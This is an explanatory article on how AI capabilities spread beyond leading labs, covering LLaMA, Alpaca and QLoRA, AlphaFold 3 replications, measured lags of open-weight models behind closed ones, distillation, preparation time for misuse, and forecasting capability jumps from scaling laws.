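At the end of 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that the top three developers, then OpenAI, DeepMind and Google (whose main AI group has since merged with DeepMind), would publish less about their language models than in the previous three years. That seems to have happened. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, training compute, data and training method. Google described its PaLM model in detail in 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 a year later. Google and OpenAI have both released open-weight models since then, but not their best ones.

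The forecast did not cover other developers, many of which became more open. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Baidu went from no models on Hugging Face to over 100 within a year, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before, according to Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in summer 2025. The leaders now reveal less about how they train their models, so outsiders know less about how the best ones work than they did in 2022. But outsiders can download far better models than they could then, because companies slightly behind the leaders release much more.

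### LLaMA's fast one

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. The 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being less than a tenth of its size. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, much as it had with OPT-175B. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file directly from one another.

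A week later, on 10 March, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp. It ran the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits rather than 16, which shrank the model from about 14 gigabytes to 4. Gerganov described the program as "hacked in an evening".

LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. On 13 March a Stanford group fixed much of this with Alpaca. They paid under $500 to have one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 example instructions with responses, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them in three hours on eight GPUs, for under $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and those of OpenAI's model 89 times.

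Alpaca came out 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. Its developers were no more skilled than the people who had waited two years for a GPT-3 they could run themselves. They had very little computing power, but they had the weights of a good base model, which Meta had paid to train.

### Fine-tuning 65 billion weights on one chip

The largest LLaMA was still out of reach for most of these people, because fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model. The usual method keeps four things for every weight: the weight itself (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes), and two running averages that the Adam optimizer needs (4 bytes each). For the 65-billion-weight model, that comes to

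65 billion × 12 bytes = 780 GB

or ten high-end chips with 80 GB each, before counting any working memory.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, avoids most of this. It freezes each of the model's large matrices W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + B × A

In the largest LLaMA, a typical W is 8,192 by 8,192, or 67 million numbers. If B is 8,192 by 64 and A is 64 by 8,192, together they hold about 1 million numbers, 1.6% as many as W. B × A has the same shape as W but can change it only in 64 independent directions. This is usually enough, because fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model uses what it has already learned. The frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, but at 2 bytes each they still take 130 GB.

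*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues), which appeared on 23 May 2023, combined LoRA with 4-bit storage. It splits the weights into blocks of 64, divides each weight by the largest in its block, and rounds the result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels, the most that four bits can represent. Most weights are small, so the levels lie closer together near zero. If the largest weight in a block is 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.035 becomes 0.35. The nearest level is 0.338, so the weight becomes 0.0338 when QLoRA converts it back to 16 bits for a calculation. QLoRA trains only the LoRA matrices.

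| Stored in memory | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 65 billion × 0.5 bytes | 32.5 GB |
| Scaling factors for the blocks | 65 billion × 0.127 bits | 1.0 GB |
| LoRA matrices, with gradients and averages | 0.8 billion × 12 bytes | 9.6 GB |
| Total | | About 43 GB |

This fits on one 48 GB chip, with just under 5 GB left for intermediate results. If that runs out, QLoRA temporarily moves some of the optimizer's data to the computer's ordinary memory.

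Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model on about 9,000 conversations in 24 hours on a single GPU. Renting the GPU for that long would cost perhaps $20. Meta had needed about a million GPU-hours to train the original model. The resulting chatbot, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Imitation copied style more than ability

That 99.3% figure is doubtful, and Dettmers and colleagues warned that chatbot benchmarks of this kind were not trustworthy. Two days after QLoRA, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which explained why. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, as many hobbyists were doing, then tested them in two ways.

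Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that closely resembled their training examples. They had learned to write in ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed errors in the content. Using a larger base model improved performance, but adding more imitation data had little effect.

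So Alpaca's near-tie with OpenAI's model shows that a cheap dataset can make a small model sound like a much better one, but not that $600 buys the same abilities. Some kinds of imitation do improve ability, however. The s1 project more than doubled a Qwen model's AIME score with 1,000 examples that showed the working as well as the answer. Its base model was also much stronger than Alpaca's, so fine-tuning had more ability to bring out.

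### AlphaFold 3, a paper without code

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. The paper described the algorithm in detail but came without code or weights. Scientists could use the program only on DeepMind's website, which allowed ten predictions a day and a limited choice of molecules. After more than 1,000 of them signed a letter of protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

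Other developers built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 without waiting for DeepMind's code. The Chinese company Baidu described its version, HelixFold3, in late August and released the code. On 9 September Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 with its weights. DeepMind published its code on 11 November, for non-commercial use only, and gave the weights to academics who applied. Within a week, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with training code and weights that companies could also use.

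The copies performed well. PoseBusters is a benchmark of 428 structures in which the program has to place a small molecule to within 0.2 nanometres of its true position. Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The copies also shared a weakness with AlphaFold 3. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and ByteDance's Protenix on structures published after their training data ended, and all four did much worse on molecules unlike those they had trained on.

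Withholding the code therefore delayed capable competitors by about four months at most, and they would have spent some of that time on training anyway. GPT-3 took far longer to replicate, even though its paper also described the method, largely because it needed more compute. Chai-1 trained for about 30 days on 128 GPUs, or some 92,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the largest LLaMA had taken. Its training data, mostly structures from the Protein Data Bank, was free to download, and OpenFold, a public copy of AlphaFold 2, provided some of the code. Biologists without a machine-learning team gained nothing from the published method, data or code until somebody released a working model.

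### Which obstacle each release removes

A paper supplies the missing knowledge, which can be enough for a developer that already has engineers and chips, as it was for DeepMind after GPT-3 and for Baidu after AlphaFold 3. Released code saves an expert team weeks of engineering and an amateur team months, though the saving may be shrinking now that AI agents write so much code. Neither a paper nor code helps much if a developer can't pay for the training run.

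Weights remove that cost and most of the engineering, but not the cost of running the model, which varies enormously. The largest open-weight model of 2026 has about 2.78 trillion weights, according to The AI Wire. Even at 4 bits each, these take up 1,390 GB and need eighteen chips with 80 GB of memory each. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent those chips by the hour, but a hobbyist with a gaming computer has to use a smaller model.

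Weights help the leading developers much less. Those companies already had better models when OPT-175B and BLOOM came out, and probably learned little from the two releases. Released weights mainly spread existing capabilities, while papers and code can also help other developers create new ones.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on a computer with no internet connection, and it keeps working if the developer objects, changes the licence or goes bankrupt. A safety update from the developer only takes effect if the user installs it. Stanford took its public Alpaca demonstration offline shortly after launch, citing the cost and the model's tendency to make false statements. But the data and code were already public, and others had reproduced the model on a single gaming GPU.

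Legal pressure affects websites and companies more than the copies of model weights that people already have. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that helped people obtain LLaMA in March 2023, but the torrent sharing the weights had no central server to shut down. When the company Runway deleted its popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, users uploaded it again.

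Conversions make released weights harder to withdraw. To run a Qwen model in llama.cpp, a user needs it in a format called GGUF. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face has 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba published 54. If Alibaba found a dangerous flaw and deleted its own conversions, the other 28,477 would still be available.

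## How long after the leading labs do openly available models reach the same level?

For most of 2026, the best open-weight models have been roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, and about eight months behind on some sets of tests that include non-public questions. This lag matters to anyone worried about a capability because nobody can recall open weights once they are released. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from how people measure the lag.

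### Counting the days

The usual method is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and subtract the dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

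By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The lag grows by one day every day and falls only when someone releases a better open model, so lags measured on release day are the low points. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which came out on 1 December.

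These figures all give the age of the closed models that open ones can match today, but a defender would like to know when an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the index with 368. Fable 5.2 was released on 9 November, so an open model would match it in mid-January 2027 if the lag were 64 days, as it was for Kimi, or in early May if it were 175 days, as it was for Ergo.

### Why eight points came to only four months

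Epoch AI made the same comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the ECI. On average, the best open-weight model was four months and 8 points behind, though the frontier has recently taken about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out more than eight months apart.

Most of the mismatch comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for when an open model has caught up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model can "catch up" with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.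 The 8-point gap is also a plain difference between scores, so it corresponds to the six-month lag.

The remaining month is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points. Some of that month probably also comes from the size of the steps between models. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with a score of 153.5. So 1.9 points of the later gap, or about a month and a half of normal progress, already existed at the start of those five months.

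A reasonable estimate is that an open model might be as good as the leading labs' models after four months and probably is after six. Someone preparing for an attack should plan around the four-month figure, which comes from the lenient rule.

Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has grown slightly in months. It has probably grown more in capability, because the frontier now moves faster. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind, less than its predecessors were, but added that "the months are denser now". Six months of progress is 7 ECI points at the current pace, compared with 3 at the pace of non-reasoning models.

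### Different tests give different lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
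|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Not public | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% |

Developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally include them in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the public hacking puzzles. Another reason is that both models get nearly everything right in school mathematics, so the test can't show a difference between them. CAISI is an American body judging a Chinese competitor, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

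Other open models show the same pattern as DeepSeek. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in the first half of 2026 were about 8–10 months behind the leading labs on private questions and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Some of that difference may be an artefact, since people who run private tests often access open models through outside hosts, which don't always run them properly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for the next leading open model. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

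The lag also depends on the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only a model from nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

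Epoch AI found a lag of 6–7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on a cyber index. The index draws on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw, and open models seem to be weak at this. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

In a few areas there is no lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 entered a public contest in which developers vote on website code in first place. But on a test of professional office work, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means Fable 5 should win about 63% of direct comparisons.

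Mozilla also estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the research group METR. METR rates a model by how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, and Mozilla's fit puts open ones about 4.4 months behind. At any given moment, closed models can therefore handle tasks

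2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long

If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open one can do a task of about 7 hours. In the same fit, the length of task that open models can do doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their fitted rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which is a reason to be careful about extrapolating these rates.

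Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured the delay separately for each new kind of model. In their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match o1, the first reasoning model, which DeepSeek's updated R1 did in May 2025. Raschka counted from the same day in September 2024 to the original R1 and got 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues' figure is about twice as long because the original R1 scored 12 points below o1 in their tests, but level with the first version of o1 on the index Raschka used.

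Among models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. The evidence for this trend is weak, because it rests on only three eras whose boundaries they chose themselves, and if the six-month figure is used, the catch-up time fell by much less than half in the latest era. They also say that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

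| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |
| Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 with the strict rule) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to match the first good agents | 4.8 to 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on a long attack |
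| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, partly non-public, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

### How followers keep up

A lag of a few months is surprisingly short, given how much less computing power the developers of open models have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

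Open models catch up partly because their developers can use published methods and learn from models such as o1 that something is possible. Researchers also spread ideas when they change jobs and talk to one another. Developers who start later have lower costs because they can use cheaper chips and better algorithms.

Followers can also use distillation, querying the leader's model as ordinary customers and fine-tuning their own model on the answers. How well this works depends on the size of the follower's model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the one with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% on GPQA, fairly close to R1's 71.5%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%.

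Followers also distil the leader's models without permission. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax alone may have got 100 billion from Claude.

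Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, mainly because most forms of copying also help the leaders. Leading companies read the followers' papers and hire their researchers, and if both sides save the same share of their compute, the gap stays tenfold. Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, and the leader would move on in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out a lot for themselves.

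Distillation is the exception, since it helps the follower much more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably less than tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. A distilled model may do well only on the kinds of task it has copied, and it probably still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason broadly. A leader can also prevent followers from distilling its best model by not releasing it to the public.

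Narrow copying could explain why Kimi K3 did far worse at building cyberattacks than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder names distillation as a possible cause. If Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, those answers may have contained few working attacks, because Anthropic tries to block requests for them. But Moonshot may instead have trained the model less on hacking.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

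Even without any copying, capabilities would spread as training became cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their model of this process is simple. Better chips give a developer more operations per dollar, better algorithms give more performance per operation, and the two together determine what performance p an investment i can buy:

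p = f_algorithms(f_hardware(i))

As both functions improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, including for the richest developers (the performance effect).

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and the cost falls fourfold each year. That rate is close to the combined effect of better algorithms, usually estimated to cut costs 2.7-fold a year, and chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two years.

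| Years from now | Cost of the capability | What $100 million buys, at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million of training |
| 1 | $25 million | $400 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $1.6 billion |
| 5 | $98,000 | $102 billion |

A company with $6.3 million can afford the capability after two years, and a research group with $98,000 can afford it after five. By then the original developer, without raising its budget, can train a model that would cost $102 billion to train today. The developer with the most money still reaches each new capability first.

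The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the measured lags. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls fourfold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 20 months behind (log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years). With Anson Ho's faster estimate for algorithms, ten times a year, it should be about 10 months behind. The measured lags are mostly shorter than either. If distillation reduced the effective gap from tenfold to threefold, the predicted lag would be 5 to 10 months, much closer to the measured ones. This doesn't prove that distillation is the cause, because the tenfold figure compares total spending, and followers may put a larger share of theirs into the models they release.

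Pilz and colleagues also discuss the limits of their model. It assumes that everyone has the same methods and that budgets stay constant, but leading companies now publish less, and the largest developers have raised their budgets fastest. Both trends would lengthen the lag. Released weights shorten it, because people can then use a capability without paying to train a model. A performance ceiling also shortens it, because everyone else eventually catches up once the leaders can't get noticeably better at a task. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

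### Using the lag to prepare

If the richest developers reach a dangerous capability first, everyone else gets some notice. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this notice period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, that might mean helping power and water companies improve their security and planning how to recover from an attack. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines.

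Toner's argument depends on distinguishing the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Governments can keep track of the frontier because reaching it takes enormous computing clusters. But a model that could help a novice attack the power grid would remain dangerous long after better models existed, and building one would get cheaper every year. Trying to keep such models from everyone forever would require ever more intrusive controls, so Toner would rather use the delay before they spread.

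AISI uses the lag in much the same way and calls it "preparation time". Whether four to eight months is really available depends partly on whether the lag is counted from the end of a model's training or from its release. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, Anthropic took 114 days to release Fable 5, its public counterpart. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 after another 175 days, so the capability may have existed for 289 days, more than nine months, before anyone could download a model that had it. But only Anthropic and those it chose to tell could have used the first 114 days to prepare, so the longer lag would have given the public no more warning.

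Benchmarks that overstate the abilities of open models have the opposite effect, making the lag look shorter than it is, so defenders have more time than they think. This error is safer than overestimating the lag, though people may start to ignore warnings after several false alarms.

A general score is a poor guide to any particular danger, and in July 2026 open models still lagged behind the best closed ones at the most serious cyberattacks. A month earlier, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had advanced so far that withholding Anthropic's best model no longer achieved much. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, the strongest open model by general scores. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the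 target program in 41 attempts to attack part of the Chrome browser, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models. By that measure it was also well behind. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success. Open models are cheap enough to make this practical. AISI estimates that one run on that network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which admittedly got less far. A lag based on average performance can therefore overstate the time before the first successful attack. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder.)

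The lag may also change after a sudden jump in capabilities, when it matters most. AISI found that the lag had shortened since 2025, but warned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large gains that two closed models made in April 2026. Open models may take longer than usual to catch up if those gains came from huge training runs, or less time if they came from an idea that is easy to copy.

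In some cases there may be no buffer. Toner acknowledges that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, as adding one sentence to the prompt did for arithmetic in 2022. Those models could then gain the ability before any closed model had it. The same may be true of small specialised models. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took about a thousand times less training compute than GPT-3, so a dangerous biological tool might first appear outside the large companies. Defence can also be harder than attack in biology, and a better model may not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design.

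The delay also depends on the attacker's computing power. It is longer for someone with one gaming computer than for a group that can rent a rack of chips, but Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming computer match the frontier within a year.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, or people can recognise earlier that it is coming. If open models lag by 93 days, a reliable forecast made three months before a closed model's release would roughly double the time to prepare.

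## Can a developer predict a jump before or during training?

A developer can forecast a new model's average error very accurately by training smaller versions first. Many of its test scores can also be forecast fairly well once smaller models have begun to do the task. It is much harder to forecast when a model will first do something no earlier model could, which is the forecast that matters most for a dangerous capability.

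### Scaling laws

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures how badly it does this. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Developers average this over a large amount of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss follows a power law. In terms of training compute C, with C₀ a constant:

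loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050) = 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Similar laws hold for the number of weights (exponent 0.076) and the amount of text (0.095), as long as nothing else limits the model. Doubling the number of weights reduces the loss by about 5%.

These gains are small but very regular. The law for compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can train a few small models, draw a line through their results and extend it to a model that would cost thousands of times as much. Kaplan and colleagues could also roughly estimate the final loss of a single training run by extending the early part of its curve.

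The simple formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero. Later versions add a constant for the unavoidable part of the loss.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula

loss = a × C^b + c

to models that had taken as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute (b is negative, and c is the unavoidable part). It made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any results from that run, and tested it on the company's own program code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss came out very close to the curve.

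A loss figure says little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. The formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. This time the smaller models had up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished, and they were very accurate for the group of problems shown in the report. It says that the predictions for five other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

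The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would be most noticeable. The method works only if every model solves a problem at least once in a large number of attempts, and the smaller models solved these problems too rarely for OpenAI to estimate the pass rates. So OpenAI showed only that it could extend a trend that had already begun.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it reversed the trend.

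### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei, who led the chain-of-thought paper, also led the study that made such surprises a research topic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, because those models lack it. The paper collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights and 2 × 10²² operations of training compute. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

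A third example shows that flat scores across model sizes can be misleading. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. But PaLM later beat chance with the same kind of design and about eight times as much compute.

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) replied that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p¹⁰.

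| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers that are entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. On a test with 200 questions, the first model would most likely score nothing at all. (Tokens aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the curves they got this way look much like the published ones.)

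"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the marking method could explain apparent jumps, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. All-or-nothing marking produced a jump, but counting the wrong digits in the same answers showed smooth improvement. With many more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance under the strict marking. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two marking rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise, so a small change in probability can change the score from zero to one.

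However, people usually care about whether a model completes the whole task. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a cyberattack that fails at the last step has still failed. When a model's accuracy per token rises modestly, from 0.90 to 0.99, its success rate on a ten-token task rises from about one in three to nine in ten. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that the measure that matters for policy may itself be all-or-nothing.

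The way answers are scored doesn't explain every sudden jump either. When Snell and colleagues scored two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability of the right answer, the ability still appeared suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which suggests that something inside the networks had reorganised. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes an earlier study of 34 transformers. After training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, all those with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text.

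Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is strongest for tasks that require long, exact answers. For these tasks, a developer can track the smooth measure instead of the final score. But the developer has to know which task to watch and have the right answers to it before any model can do it. Even then, the developer may not be able to predict when the jump will come. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, and they could not tell from the loss at what model size the scores would start to rise.

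### How well developers can forecast test scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed data from an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. Small details could change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which offered the models more answer choices and differed in other details. The 39% figure is a somewhat strict count, because Lourie and colleagues looked for one simple kind of trend, and a more flexible curve might fit some of the other tasks.

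A team at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted A and α separately for each of 12 benchmarks, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the mathematical word problems of GSM8K. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a closer forecast for a single model, which was predicted to score 0.384 on a collection of language tasks and scored 0.387.

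These results conflict with Lourie and colleagues' less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in the same way and fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their method therefore can't forecast an ability that has not yet appeared.

Accurate forecasts seem to depend heavily on keeping the training method fixed. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. It predicted the scores of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 to within about 3 points on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, its forecast on the common-sense questions was 26 points too low. A likely reason, given in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), is that loss is a good guide to capability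 only when the training data stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise notes that models with similar compute can differ widely on the same task.

This gives the developer a large advantage over outsiders, who rarely know what data a model learned from. But developers change their data and methods between models, often because they hope for a jump, and those changes make the forecast least reliable when developers most need it.

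Giving a model more attempts at each question can reveal an ability earlier. If the model succeeds on average once in a thousand tries, a test with one try per question will probably miss the ability, but a thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) treats the number of attempts as a setting researchers can adjust to make results easier to predict.

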